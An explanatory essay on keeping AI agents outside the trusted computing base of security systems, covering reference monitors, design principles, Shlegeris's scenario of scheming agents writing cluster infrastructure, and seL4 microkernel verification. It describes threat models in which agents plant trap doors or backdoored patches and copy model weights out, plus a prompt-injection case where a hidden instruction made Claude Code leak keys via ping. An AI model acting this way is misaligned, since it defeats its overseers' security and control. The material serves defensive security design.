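# Keeping a powerful AI outside the trusted base of the systems that secure it

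## What is a trusted computing base, and when is an AI inside it?

The trusted computing base of a computer system, or trusted base for short, is all the hardware, software, settings and people whose failure or malice could break a given security policy. Security engineers use the idea to decide which parts of a system they must examine closely and which parts can fail without breaking the policy.

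AI agents are models that use tools to write code, run commands and change settings. They now write and operate a growing share of the software that protects computer systems, including the systems that confine the agents themselves. Nobody yet has a reliable way to establish that such a model is honest or that all of its work is correct. Designers therefore want systems that stay secure even if an agent is dishonest or mistaken. To build them, designers need to know when an agent is inside the trusted base, which depends on details of its access that are easy to overlook.

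### Trust and policy

In security engineering, trusting a component means depending on it, not thinking well of it. Ross Anderson (2020), in *What Is Security Engineering?*, uses the US National Security Agency's definitions: a trusted component is one whose failure can break the security policy, while a trustworthy component is one that won't fail. He gives the example of an agency employee who sells key material to a foreign diplomat. The employee is trusted, because the agency's secrets depend on him, but he is not trustworthy. Nobody can be certain that a component will never fail, so in practice "trustworthy" means that there is good reason to rely on it.

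Usage of "trusted" varies. In *Requirements and Technology for Computer Security*, Butler Lampson (1990) calls a system trusted when people believe it is secure, which is closer to the everyday sense. But he adds that a trusted system "must be trusted for something", which is true in both usages.

A security policy states the rules that a system must enforce. In Ross Anderson's example, a bank requires debits and credits to balance in each transaction and two managers to authorise anything over $1,000,000. Lampson sorts policies under four headings: secrecy (who may read information), integrity (how information may change and who may use resources), accountability (who did what) and availability (prompt service). He argues that a system can be secure only relative to a policy, just as an act can be lawful in Britain and unlawful in the United States.

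Consider a service that signs software releases. A company holds a private cryptographic key, and its customers' machines install an update only if the update carries a signature from that key. Anyone who can obtain a signature on a program of their choosing can run that program on every one of those machines. Suppose that AI agents wrote the service's code and that agents run it from day to day. The owners might set one policy under each heading:

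- Integrity: the service signs a binary (the program in the form that machines execute) only if two authorised people have approved its source code.
- Secrecy: the private key never leaves the device that holds it.
- Accountability: every signature leaves an entry in a public log.
- Availability: an approved release gets its signature within an hour.

### The reference monitor

The standard account of how a machine can enforce a policy comes from a study for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Existing defences put a barrier around the machine and its users, but did not protect against a malicious user who had an account and could write programs.

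*Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) described the operating systems of the time as having more than 100,000 instructions, most of which ran with unrestricted access to memory. A flaw almost anywhere could therefore give an attacker control of the whole machine. Teams that tried to break into such systems had succeeded every time. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) pointed out that even a failed attempt would have left the system's security unknown.

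The study's remedy was to gather the checking into one place, the reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the monitor compares the request with a list of what that program's user may do. The mechanism has to meet three requirements:

1. It must be tamper-proof. If an attacker can alter it, its decisions mean nothing.
2. The system must always invoke it. If designers exempt some group of programs from the check, those programs become part of the security apparatus, and they too must be tamper-proof and small.
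3. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case. In the second volume James Anderson equates this with being capable of proof.

James Anderson showed that an existing system, a Honeywell computer, failed the second requirement. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor would have failed the third requirement, because it contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, which was far too many.

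The reference monitor also depends on things outside it. Something must identify users correctly, someone must guard the building and the communication lines, and the hardware must work.

### The trusted base and its design rules

The US Department of Defense (1985) turned these ideas into an evaluation standard, *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, which engineers call the Orange Book. It defines the trusted computing base as "the totality of protection mechanisms within a computer system", meaning the hardware, firmware and software that together enforce a security policy. By this definition, every system that enforces a policy has a trusted base, which can be anything from a small dedicated component to the entire system. When developers add security to a finished product, the base spreads over much of it. Evaluators then have to rely on testing, and because no test of something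 so complex can be exhaustive, the standard limits such products to its lower grades.

The standard requires designers to build the base so that the elements outside it "need not be trusted to maintain protection". An AI is therefore outside the base only if the system is designed so that its protection does not depend on trusting the AI.

The standard's definition covers only mechanisms, but according to its glossary, these depend on administrators entering the right parameters, such as each user's clearance. Even a perfect monitor fails if a clearance is wrong, so the broader definition at the start of this section also includes settings and people. Ross Anderson gives another reason for the broader definition. He says that vendors tend to use "system" to mean a product, while a business has to include its staff and customers, and that neglecting the human components is one of the largest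 causes of security failure.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight principles for designing a trusted computing base. Teachers still use them, and *Principles* (Levchenko, 2017) reproduces the original page for a university course. Six of the eight bear on where to place AI agents.

- *Economy of mechanism.* Keep the design small and simple. Normal use does not expose a mistake that opens an improper path, because normal users never try the path, so people have to find the mistake by inspecting the code line by line.
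- *Fail-safe defaults.* Refuse access unless a rule permits it. A mistake in a rule that grants access tends to produce a refusal, which somebody soon notices. A mistake in a rule that denies access tends to let people in quietly.
- *Complete mediation.* Check every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance.
- *Open design.* Assume that attackers know how the mechanism works, and rest its security on keys or passwords, which are easier to protect. Sceptical outsiders can then examine the mechanism without weakening it.
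- *Separation of privilege.* Where feasible, require two keys with different holders, so that one accident, deception or breach of trust is not enough.
- *Least privilege.* Give each program and user only the rights that the job needs. This limits the damage from an error, and it leaves fewer programs to audit when somebody suspects misuse.

### The membership test

A component belongs to the trusted base if the worst thing its access allows could break the policy. This test follows from the definition of "trusted". Access includes indirect effects, such as writing a file that another program will later act on. Neither the likelihood of misbehaviour nor its cause, whether a bug, a bribe or a successful deception by an outsider, affects the result. Engineers assess likelihood, which is a matter of trustworthiness, after they know what is in the base.

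The answer can change with the policy. The table gives the test's result for each part of an unimproved version of the signing service.

| Part | What it does | Policies it could break |
|---|---|---|
| Source repository | Stores the code that approvers read and build machines fetch | Integrity, availability |
| Build machines and compiler | Turn source code into a binary | Integrity, availability |
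| Rules and list of approvers | Define what counts as an approval | Integrity, availability |
| Approval checker | Compares each request with the approvals, logs it, then forwards or refuses it | Integrity, accountability, availability |
| Computer and operating system under the checker | Run the checker | Integrity, accountability, availability |
| Signing device | Holds the private key and makes signatures | All four |
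| Administrator accounts | Update the service and change its settings | Integrity, accountability, availability; secrecy too if they can update the signing device |
| Public log | Stores a record of signatures | Accountability |
| Human approvers | Read source code and approve it | Integrity if two collude; availability if they withhold approval |
| Status page | Displays the queue, with read-only access | None |

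The build machines are inside the base for integrity, because they could produce a binary that does not match the approved source. They are outside it for the secrecy of the private key, because they never touch the key. A checker that refuses every request does not harm integrity, but it makes the system unavailable. Lampson gives a similar example of a traffic light that shows red in all directions. The light meets its own safety specification, which forbids two conflicting greens, but drivers lose patience and start to ignore it, so the crossing as a whole may no longer be safe.

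The wording of a policy can change what belongs in the trusted base. Lampson contrasts two rules about availability. The first requires that a terminal be down for less than ten minutes a month on average, so a failure of the power supply or the telephone line can break it. The second requires only that no input from an ordinary user bring down another user's terminal, so an enemy who cuts the telephone line does not violate it.

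### Five roles for an AI

*Author of code.* An agent that writes the approval checker could leave a trap door in it, a hidden mechanism that turns off protection when someone enters, for example, a special sequence of keys. This could happen months after the agent has lost all access. If nobody checks the code, its author is inside the base whenever the code is. James Anderson drew this conclusion about human programmers in 1972, and wanted fully cleared people to write the security functions in a secure environment. He was equally suspicious of compilers, and said someone had to either certify that a compiler had no trap doors or check its output. Clearance gives a reason to rely on an author who remains in the base, but it has no obvious counterpart for a model, so with an AI author we have to rely mostly on independent checks of the output. An agent that writes only the status page is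 outside the base, provided that the page has only read access.

*Author of the policy or specification.* Suppose an agent drafts the rule about two approvals, and the draft lets one person approve from two accounts. The checker will enforce that rule and sign releases that only one person has approved. Those releases comply with the written rule, so the test here has to use the policy that the owners intended. An agent whose draft takes effect without a competent check is inside the base for every policy that the draft expresses.

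Whether an AI code reviewer is inside the trusted computing base depends on how its verdict is used. If the agent only adds comments, and two people still read the code and decide for themselves, the worst it can do is fail to mention a flaw, and the integrity policy still relies on the two people. If they begin to skim whatever the agent has passed, their approval is effectively the agent's. An agent that can veto a release is inside the base for availability. If the owners count an agent's approval as one of the two, the agent cannot get a bad release signed alone, but it can with one dishonest or careless human. Two copies of the same model make a poor pair of approvers. Lampson explains that separating duties is valuable because subversion then requires collusion, but copies of one model may fall for the same deceptive input without colluding.

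*Operator.* An agent that can only restart the service could keep it down, so it is inside the trusted base for availability but outside it for other security properties. Operators usually need more access than that to install patches, edit settings, and restore machines from backup. An agent with administrator rights could replace the checker or add a name to the list of approvers, so it is inside for integrity too. Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of complete mediation covers recovery and maintenance for this reason, since operators do much of their work then.

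*Holder of keys.* An agent with a copy of the private signing key can sign anything from anywhere without the approval checker seeing the request. It can also pass the key to others, and cancelling the agent's accounts afterwards does not recover the key. An agent that can only submit signing requests, which the checker may refuse, does not have this power.

One agent can hold several of these roles at once. In the signing service, the agents that run the checker may also have written it. Even careful restrictions on what they may do as operators give little protection if they left a trap door in the checker when they wrote it.

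### Calling a model untrusted

Marking the model as "untrusted" on the architecture diagram, as many designs for AI agents do, does not change what the model can do. If an "untrusted" agent can install a new version of the approval checker, it meets the integrity test for membership in the trusted computing base.

Some systems depend on the model less visibly, by relying on its training to make it refuse forbidden actions. The model then acts as the reference monitor. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, observe that this puts a component whose behaviour is probabilistic and partly opaque at the centre of the trusted base. They imagine a monitor that correctly refuses 99% of unauthorised requests. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 of them would have a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of getting through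 at least once. A capable attacker would do better by searching for inputs that look harmless but cause a violation. No one can currently prove that a language model will always enforce a policy, and Christodorescu and colleagues think that provable defences on such a base may be impossible.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) sets out the conditions a system must meet before its model can accurately be called untrusted. The design must not assume that the model will behave well. A reference monitor must check every security-relevant action before it happens. The trusted base then consists of the host operating system, the mechanisms that isolate the model, the policy and the monitor. Every interface the model can reach must withstand attack by the model, just as an operating system's kernel (its most privileged part) must withstand a hostile program. Meeting these conditions does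 not show that the policy expresses what its owners meant.

A flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, shows how one overlooked command can put a model inside the trusted base. The product required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown destinations, but it let the agent run "ping", a common tool for testing network connections, without asking. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how an attacker could hide an instruction in a code file that led the agent to read secret access keys and include them in the address it pinged. Looking up that address sent the keys to the attacker's server. Because ping needed no approval, keeping the keys secret depended on the model's ability to resist the planted instruction, which put the model inside the trusted base for that policy.

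## How much security infrastructure will AI agents have to write?

An agent that writes part of the trusted base is inside that base unless someone independently checks its code. Owners could avoid this problem by never letting agents write such code, but that may not be practical. Buck Shlegeris (2025), of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, discusses this problem in *How much novel security-critical infrastructure do you need during the singularity?* He imagines an AI company that uses huge numbers of agents to do its research. The agents are scheming, meaning they are carefully trying to take over the company. He asks how the company could still prevent a catastrophic security failure, such as the agents copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) to machines outside the company.

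### Users and developers of a cluster

The agents work on a cluster, a large group of networked machines that run many people's computing jobs. Shlegeris distinguishes agents that use the cluster from agents that develop it.

Agents that are only users have about the same permissions as a machine learning researcher at Google DeepMind. They write a program and submit it as a job to the scheduler, which decides when and where it runs. The infrastructure stops the job from affecting anything its owner isn't allowed to affect. The agents make few changes to the scheduler or to the hypervisors, which isolate jobs running on the same server.

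Agents working as developers rewrite the scheduler, the operating system kernel, the routers, and the drivers for the links between GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing). Shlegeris finds this case much scarier because it gives the agents a large and confusing set of extra places to attack.

Suppose the policy is that no job may read or alter another job's data. Developers are inside the trusted base for this policy, while users are outside it as long as the infrastructure can withstand their attacks.

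Agents that only use the infrastructure can still be inside the trusted base for other policies. An agent whose task is to generate training data can poison the data without exceeding its permissions. An agent with legitimate access to a model's weights may be able to run an unauthorised copy of the model. Shlegeris also doubts that even a well-secured commercial cloud would hold against vastly superintelligent agents that spent the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of human years attacking it. So he treats agent-written infrastructure as adding to the dangers that agents already create as users.

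### Would the new code be inside the base?

Shlegeris gives four reasons why a company might change its infrastructure a great deal, based on his own thinking and conversations with infrastructure experts. He says he is quite unsure how things will turn out. Not all four reasons require new code inside the trusted base.

**Giving up isolation for speed.** Companies currently use extra computing power to save their researchers' time. For example, researchers repeatedly rebuild containers (packages that hold a program and everything it needs) to avoid software conflicts. Cheap AI labour could reverse this trade. Shlegeris uses a scenario from the forecast *AI 2027* in which the leading company has 7 times as much computing power as in mid-2025, but the equivalent of about 10,000 times as many human coders. Each coder would then have roughly a thousandth of the computing power a coder had in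 mid-2025. To use it efficiently, agents might share a server, or even a single user account, instead of working on separate machines.

Running several agents under one account needs no new code, but it makes the trusted base larger. An operating system mostly decides what a program may do based on the account it runs under, so it cannot protect one agent's files from another agent on the same account. Each agent could therefore alter the others' work, so the trusted base for the integrity of that work has to include all of them.

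Separate accounts on a shared server would protect the files but leave side channels, which are ways of learning about another job from its effect on a shared resource. If two jobs share a cache (a small, fast memory), the owner of either job can learn something about the other by timing their own job's reads. Giving each job a fixed part of the cache closes this channel, but wastes that part whenever its job is not using it.

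In a reply published with the essay, a commenter argues that isolation may be more efficient because it stops one worker's mistakes from ruining everyone else's work. Shlegeris answers that agents could get most of this benefit by agreeing on conventions, such as which files each may write to, but that conventions give no protection against a scheming agent. The commenter doubts that agents would follow conventions reliably enough, and says they would have to comply about 99.9999% of the time before engineers could stop suspecting interference whenever they saw a bug. The commenter guesses that human engineers comply between 70% and 99% of the time, and that a superhuman coder might reach 99.99%.

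These numbers are only guesses, but the commenter's argument gives even companies that care only about speed a reason to keep real isolation. The commenter would instead look for efficiency in more detailed configuration systems, but concedes that these could be new security-critical infrastructure.

**Adopting new hardware.** New devices need new drivers, and a driver that runs with the kernel's privileges is inside the trusted base. Shlegeris points out that networking equipment for AI is changing quickly and that some of it lets customers install their own programs. One example is a router that performs "all-reduce", an operation that training runs constantly use to combine numbers from many machines and send the result back to all of them.

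Whether a router's code is inside the trusted base depends on what the router does. If it only forwards encrypted and authenticated data, the worst it can do is delay or drop the data, so its code is inside the base for availability but not for secrecy. A router that adds up the numbers it receives normally has to read them and could return a wrong total, so its code is inside the base for the integrity of the training run.

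Another commenter thinks hardware suppliers will prevent many of these changes, because Nvidia has little incentive to share its low-level code and AI companies cannot easily rewrite code they cannot see. This would keep the AI company's own agents out of that code, but the company would still be trusting Nvidia and any agents Nvidia uses. The argument applies less to companies that design their own chips, as Google does.

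**Rewriting code to make it faster.** Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which models speed up a program that trains a small AI model. The program must still pass the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times faster. A skilled human would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic cautions that these are not real-world training speedups, because the result depends on how inefficient the original program is.

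A program like this runs as an ordinary job, so agents can rewrite it while remaining users. Shlegeris guesses that most gains in training efficiency will come from such code and from new model designs, though he says low-level network configuration may be an exception.

The possible speedup from rewriting the base depends on the base's share of the running time. If that share is *s*, cutting the base's running time to zero would make the whole workload 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast, a limit that engineers call Amdahl's law. The limit is about 1.05 for a share of 5%, and about 1.43 if jobs spend 30% of their time waiting for a network that agents could make instantaneous. Shlegeris does not know the real share, but even a 5% gain would be tempting, since it would be worth about $500 million a year on a cluster that costs $10 billion a year.

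A company may rebuild its software for security because it fears that adversaries know of flaws in off-the-shelf software or have planted backdoors in it. Shlegeris says that employees of AI companies often propose rewriting everything for this reason. A company might also move quickly to a datacentre with stronger physical security and have to replace an existing cloud provider's software because it can no longer use it.

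In both cases the new code goes into the trusted base. If agents write it, the company replaces the risk that a stranger planted a backdoor with the risk that an agent did. One commenter on the essay suggests giving the job to a model too weak to pose a catastrophic risk, but worries that such a model might already be sneaky enough to plant a backdoor.

### How much code AI already writes

AI companies report that their models now write most of their code. According to Amplifying's *Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic reported in its October 2026 filing for its stock market listing that Claude accounted for over 90% of internal code contributions in September. Anthropic also reported that the average daily volume of code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 average.

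Anthropic's earlier figure was for May 2026, when it could attribute over 80% of the lines merged into production code to Claude, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic considers this figure conservative, because its attribution has gaps and some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools.

In spring 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 25% in 2024 (Semafor, *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated*, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put his company's share at roughly 80% that same spring (The Next Web, *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company's code*, 2026).

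None of these percentages shows who writes the trusted base. Suppose a company merges ten million lines of code in a year, and 100,000 of them, or 1%, are security-critical. If AI wrote 90% of the total, agents could have written all of the security-critical lines or none of them.

The figures are also a poor measure of productivity. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstated the real productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, likewise notes that 8 times as much code does not mean 8 times as much research. Kwa still estimates from models that coding agents more than doubled researchers' effective output, if the code is as good as before, though others at METR disagree with the analysis.

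OpenAI's *Harness engineering* provides some direct evidence of agents working on infrastructure. Three engineers directed agents that built a software product from an empty repository. After five months, the repository held about a million lines of code, including infrastructure and internal tools. The agents also wrote the initial configuration for the automated checks on new code. If changes must pass those checks before being merged, the configuration is part of the trusted base for enforcing that rule.

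At Anthropic, an upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster. Claude tried one setting at a time and found the cause in about two hours. An agent that debugs a cluster does more than submit jobs, even if it writes no new infrastructure.

### Who reviews the code

Kanchwala (2026) quotes Pichai in *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* as saying that engineers approve the AI-generated code. Anthropic's engineers direct and review Claude's work, and an automated Claude reviewer also reads every proposed change before it can merge. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes no separate rule for who may write or approve security-critical code.

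It does report that human review has become a bottleneck. If the volume of code per engineer rises 45-fold and engineers spend as much time reviewing as before, each line gets about 2% of the review time it used to get. Anthropic examined past incidents on its claude.ai service and found that automated review would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind them. That is useful for quality, but human engineers wrote that code, so the result does not show how often Claude would catch a backdoor hidden by another copy of Claude.

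### Freezing a small base

A company could respond by keeping its trusted base small and changing it rarely, and only after thorough human review. Agents could rewrite everything else at any time.

For this to work, the company has to separate the parts that enforce security from the parts around them. A scheduler, for example, looks for an efficient way to place jobs on machines and makes sure that each job gets only the access its owner is entitled to. These two tasks do not have to be in the same program. Agents could write and constantly improve the placement code, while a small frozen component enforced the access rules by checking every placement before it took effect. A bad placement could then waste computing power or delay a job, but could not give the job access to another job's data. In this way, much of the code that agents would have reason to rewrite could sit outside the trusted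 base for secrecy and integrity, although the placement code would still be inside it for availability.

Freezing the trusted base lets human reviewers concentrate on a small amount of code that stays the same long enough for them to understand it. It also limits who could have planted a backdoor in it. If people finished the base before agents were capable enough to hide one, later agents could still attack it from outside, but they would not have written any of its code.

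One drawback is lower performance, since the company might have to forgo routers that add up numbers, or accept idle capacity where it gives each job a fixed share of a resource. Competitors that accept more risk would not have this drawback. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. A company that believes this will find it hard to leave performance unused. The company would also have to reopen the frozen base from time to time, because the base would lack drivers for devices that did not exist when people wrote it.

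Slow patching may be the more serious drawback. Anthropic reports that in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, its effort to find flaws in important software, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic, the bottleneck in defence is now fixing flaws fast enough rather than finding them. A small base should contain fewer flaws than a large one, but each flaw stays open until people have written and reviewed a fix. If the company uses agents to search for flaws, those agents will know about each flaw they find before it is fixed.

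The company will therefore want a way to make urgent repairs, and every repair is new code inside the trusted base. A scheming agent could report a real flaw and offer a patch that fixes it but also adds a backdoor. Reviewers would have to either leave the flaw open while they examined the patch slowly or approve the patch in a hurry. One reply to Shlegeris suggests accepting infrastructure from an untrusted model only with a formal proof that it meets a specification written by a human or a trusted model. Reviewers would then rely less on reading the patch and more on the specification and the proof checker.

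## How small can the trusted part be made, and what does a verified microkernel guarantee?

A company that wants to freeze its trusted base first has to work out how small the base can be. Suppose the signing service began as one program on one Linux server. The program receives requests over the network, checks approvals, keeps the private key in memory, makes signatures and writes the log. Nearly all the software on that machine is in the trusted base for the key's secrecy.

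### Shrinking the base

Engineers can shrink such a base in five steps.

1. *Fix the policy.* The policy determines what belongs in the base. Here the rule is that the private key never leaves the component that holds it.
2. *Find what can break it.* A flaw in the request handling or the logging could let an attacker read the program's memory, including the key. The Linux kernel can read every program's memory. Administrators can replace the program or the kernel, and all of it depends on the hardware.
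3. *Split programs by privilege.* The designers move the key and the signing routine into a separate process, the key store, which accepts a hash (a short fingerprint of a release) and returns a signature. The code that handles requests and writes logs runs in other processes, which cannot read the key store's memory.
4. *Move code out of the kernel.* The split is no defence against a flaw in the kernel itself, so the designers also turn drivers, file systems and network code into ordinary processes.
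5. *Mediate what remains.* The processes still have to communicate. The kernel should allow only the channels that the design calls for, and the key store should refuse any message that is not a well-formed request.

A microkernel contains only the code that must run in the processor's privileged mode. Linux, Windows and macOS are monolithic, meaning most of their services run inside the kernel.

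Some popular AI agents lack even the separation in step 3. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined four agent runtimes, the programs that carry out a model's requests to use tools. In all four, the code that controls access to files runs at the same privilege level as the code that processes input. An attacker who takes over the input processing can therefore bypass the file access controls.

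Moving code out of the kernel shrinks the trusted base only if the code also loses the authority to break the policy. *The Jury Is In* (Biggs, Lee and Heiser, 2018) describes a flaw in a phone's touchscreen driver. The driver needs access to a bus, a set of wires that several chips share. An attacker who controlled the driver could use the bus to rewrite the phone's firmware or its bootloader, the code that starts the operating system. The phone did not check signatures on either, so the attacker could take control before the kernel started. Running the driver as an ordinary process would not have helped, because it would still have had access to the bus. To prevent the attack, the designers needed either to put a small component between the driver and the bus to pass on only touchscreen messages, or to make the phone reject unsigned firmware.

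Network cards raise a similar problem because they write incoming packets into memory without involving the processor, a method called direct memory access (DMA). A driver that can give the card any memory address can make it overwrite the kernel, even if the driver itself cannot access the kernel's memory.

### How many flaws to expect

The expected number of flaws in a program is its length multiplied by its flaw density. Biggs and colleagues cite published estimates of 0.5 to 6 flaws per thousand lines. The table shows the expected number of flaws at both ends of that range for a trusted base of ten thousand lines and for one of forty million, about the size of Linux.

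| Size of the base | Flaws at 0.5 per 1,000 lines | Flaws at 6 per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 lines | 5 | 60 |
| 40,000,000 lines | 20,000 | 240,000 |

Even the small base almost certainly contains a flaw. If flaws occur independently, the chance that ten thousand lines contain none is e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%, at the lowest density in the table. But most flaws do not break a given policy. If one in a hundred does, then at that density the small base has an expected 0.05 dangerous flaws and a 95% chance of having none, while the large base has an expected 200 dangerous flaws.

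In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reported that one $1.2 million run of its automated system had confirmed 948 flaws in Linux that let a program with ordinary rights gain full control of the machine. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the system's AI agents built a working attack for each flaw, at roughly $1,280 apiece. Linux has forty million lines, so that is one flaw per 42,000 lines. At the same rate, a base of ten thousand lines would be expected to contain 0.24 such flaws. The true rate is probably higher, since OpenAI also found that stronger models find more.

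But line counts are only a rough guide. Much of Linux is drivers for hardware that any one machine lacks, so an attacker on that machine can reach only part of the code. Bug density also varies with the difficulty of the code, and kernel code is difficult. Most importantly, line counts don't measure how much authority the code has. One wrong line in a configuration file can give a driver access to all of memory. The trusted base also includes more than the microkernel. If an application relies on a file server to keep its data intact, that file server is part of the application's trusted base, wherever the server runs.

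Unmitigated Risk's *Smaller, Provable, and on Hardware You Own and Operate* quotes the security researcher Dino Dai Zovi, who argues that if AI makes it 10 to 100 times easier for attackers to find and exploit flaws, unnecessary exposed code becomes 10 to 100 times more of a liability. He concludes that defenders should prioritise reducing their attack surface (the code and interfaces that an attacker can reach) and trusted bases. Unmitigated Risk adds that this principle is fifty years old, but that AI shortens the time available to apply it. Organisations could once put off shrinking an oversized trusted base for five years, because attackers were unlikely to find its flaws sooner.

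The multiplier may differ between systems, and AI also helps defenders. OpenAI's system generated patches for the flaws it found. But patching 948 flaws in a base that may contain 20,000 leaves most of them unpatched, though many of those may be harmless. Because deleted code needs no patches, Dai Zovi's conclusion does not depend on attackers gaining more from AI than defenders do.

### Would a microkernel have stopped real attacks?

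Biggs and colleagues tried to measure the benefit of a smaller trusted base. They took all 115 Linux vulnerabilities that a public database rated critical (at least 9 out of 10 in severity) as of late 2017. For each, they asked what an attacker could have done if the same services had run as separate processes on a microkernel.

They imagined a flawless security-critical application that needed a network connection, file storage and a display. They assumed the worst about every vulnerability, so if its description said it might allow arbitrary code to run, they assumed it would. Two authors classified each case independently, and the third settled any disagreement. They excluded three cases that had too little information, which left 112.

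| Effect on the application under a microkernel | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None, because of the microkernel design | 33 | 29% |
| None, provided that the microkernel is formally verified | 12 | 11% |
| Loss of a service, but no loss of secrecy or integrity | 19 | 17% |
| Some loss of secrecy or integrity | 43 | 38% |
| As bad as under Linux | 5 | 4% |

A microkernel design combined with formal verification (a mathematical proof that code meets its specification) would have eliminated 40% of the vulnerabilities. The paper's best-known figure is that 96% would no longer have been critical. The 96% includes the 38% that would still let an attacker read or change some of the application's data, for example by taking over the file server. The paper no longer counts these as critical because the attacker does not gain control of the whole machine.

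The study is a thought experiment about an operating system that does not exist, and Heiser, who co-wrote it, is one of seL4's creators. It also assumes that applications protect themselves from the services they use, for instance by encrypting their files, but acknowledges that most current applications do not. A key store should do better than the study's imaginary application, because it needs no display and perhaps no files. The study puts its statistical uncertainty at about nine percentage points, but the judgements behind each classification probably matter more.

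Verification added only 11 percentage points to the 29% that came from moving code out of the kernel. A small gain is to be expected from a list of Linux flaws, since most of Linux's code is of a kind that a microkernel leaves out. But an attacker facing a microkernel system would have reason to search the few thousand lines that remain in the kernel, and flaws there would expose the whole system.

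### How seL4 divides authority

seL4 is an open-source microkernel of about 10,000 to 12,000 lines. It passes messages between processes, controls their access to memory and processor time, and tells drivers when a device needs attention. It has no file system, network code or ordinary device drivers. System builders have to supply all of these as separate processes, which can contain flaws without putting the kernel at risk.

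A process can act on an object only if it holds an access capability for it, an unforgeable token that gives specific rights to that object. An object can be as small as one page of memory or one channel between two processes (Heiser 2026, *seL4*). The holder can make a copy with the same or fewer rights, pass it to another process, and later revoke it. A network driver might hold access capabilities for the card's control registers, its interrupt (the signal that the card needs attention), some memory for packets and a channel to the network software. The driver would then be unable even to refer to the key store's memory in a request to the kernel.

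This arrangement also helps against attacks that trick a privileged program into misusing its own rights. Suppose a logging service may write to any file, and a driver sends it a request to write a "log entry" into the list of approvers. An operating system that checks only which program is writing will allow this, because the logging service has permission. If the driver must instead supply an access capability for the file it wants written, it cannot target the list of approvers, because it never held a capability for that file.

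When the machine starts, seL4 gives the access capabilities for all free memory to one initial process, which divides the memory among the others. The kernel keeps even its own records about a process in memory that some process has handed over. A hostile process therefore cannot crash the kernel by making it run out of memory. However, the initial process is in the trusted base for every policy, because it determines what each process receives.

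### From specification to machine code

The central theorem about seL4 is functional correctness, which means that its C code does what its abstract specification describes. That specification defines what each kernel operation does, such as which records change when a process revokes an access capability. A second specification adds the data structures and algorithms. The proof shows that the second specification conforms to the first, and that the C code conforms to the second.

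"Follows" has an exact meaning here, which logicians call refinement. Every behaviour of the lower level must be a behaviour that the upper level allows:

behaviours(C code) ⊆ behaviours(detailed specification) ⊆ behaviours(abstract specification)

The theorem covers all inputs and all sequences of requests, which testing cannot. It rules out classes of flaws that attackers use against other kernels, such as writing past the end of an array, because the specification does not allow them. People who want to know what the C code can do need only read the specification.

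A program could meet its specification and still do something terrible if the specification permits it, so the seL4 researchers also proved that the specification has particular security properties. Open Secura's *Known caveats in the seL4 API and implementation* summarises two as no write without authority (integrity) and no read without authority (confidentiality). Both depend on a correct configuration. If the initial process gives a driver access to the key store's memory, the kernel will let the driver read it without contradicting the theorem.

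Integrity carries over directly from the specification to the C code. If the specification allows no unauthorised writes, and the C code does only what the specification allows, then the C code never makes an unauthorised write. Confidentiality is harder to carry over. If a specification lets the kernel return any number in reply to some request, a kernel that always returned a secret number would obey the specification and still leak the secret. Researchers therefore have to state confidentiality in a form that refinement preserves. Heiser reports that seL4's security theorems extend to its implementation.

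A confidentiality theorem about the kernel does not cover whether a message sent over a permitted channel is harmful. The key store must be able to send out signatures, so the configuration has to give it a channel. The key store could send the key itself over that channel without breaking any rule the kernel enforces. The trusted base for the key's secrecy therefore includes the key store's code as well as the kernel.

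The last step connects the C code to the binary. The original proof (Klein 2009) assumed that the compiler worked correctly. But the compiler has hundreds of thousands of lines, and it might interpret ambiguous parts of the C language differently from the proof. Researchers later built tools that prove, for each compilation of the kernel, that the binary matches the meaning the proof assigns to the C code. This takes the compiler out of the trusted base. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* cautions that two of the tools in this step give less assurance than the proof checker used for the rest.

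The original functional correctness proof of seL4 covered about 8,500 lines of C and took 200,000 lines of proof, or more than 23 for each line of code. The proofs have since grown to well over a million lines, as they now cover more theorems and more kinds of processor. Heiser puts the effort for the original proof at 11 person-years, excluding tools that other projects could reuse, while *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives about 20 person-years for the original verification. The paper's own small AI model has since proved 51.67% of a set of 660 seL4 theorems.

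Proving Linux correct in the same way is infeasible because the effort grows with roughly the square of the specification's size. If specifications grow in proportion to code, a system 4,000 times as large as a ten-thousand-line kernel would take 16 million times the effort, or about 176 million person-years. Splitting it into 4,000 equal, independent modules would reduce this to 44,000 person-years. Heiser calls such a reduction highly optimistic, since the modules' specifications would add up to more than the original.

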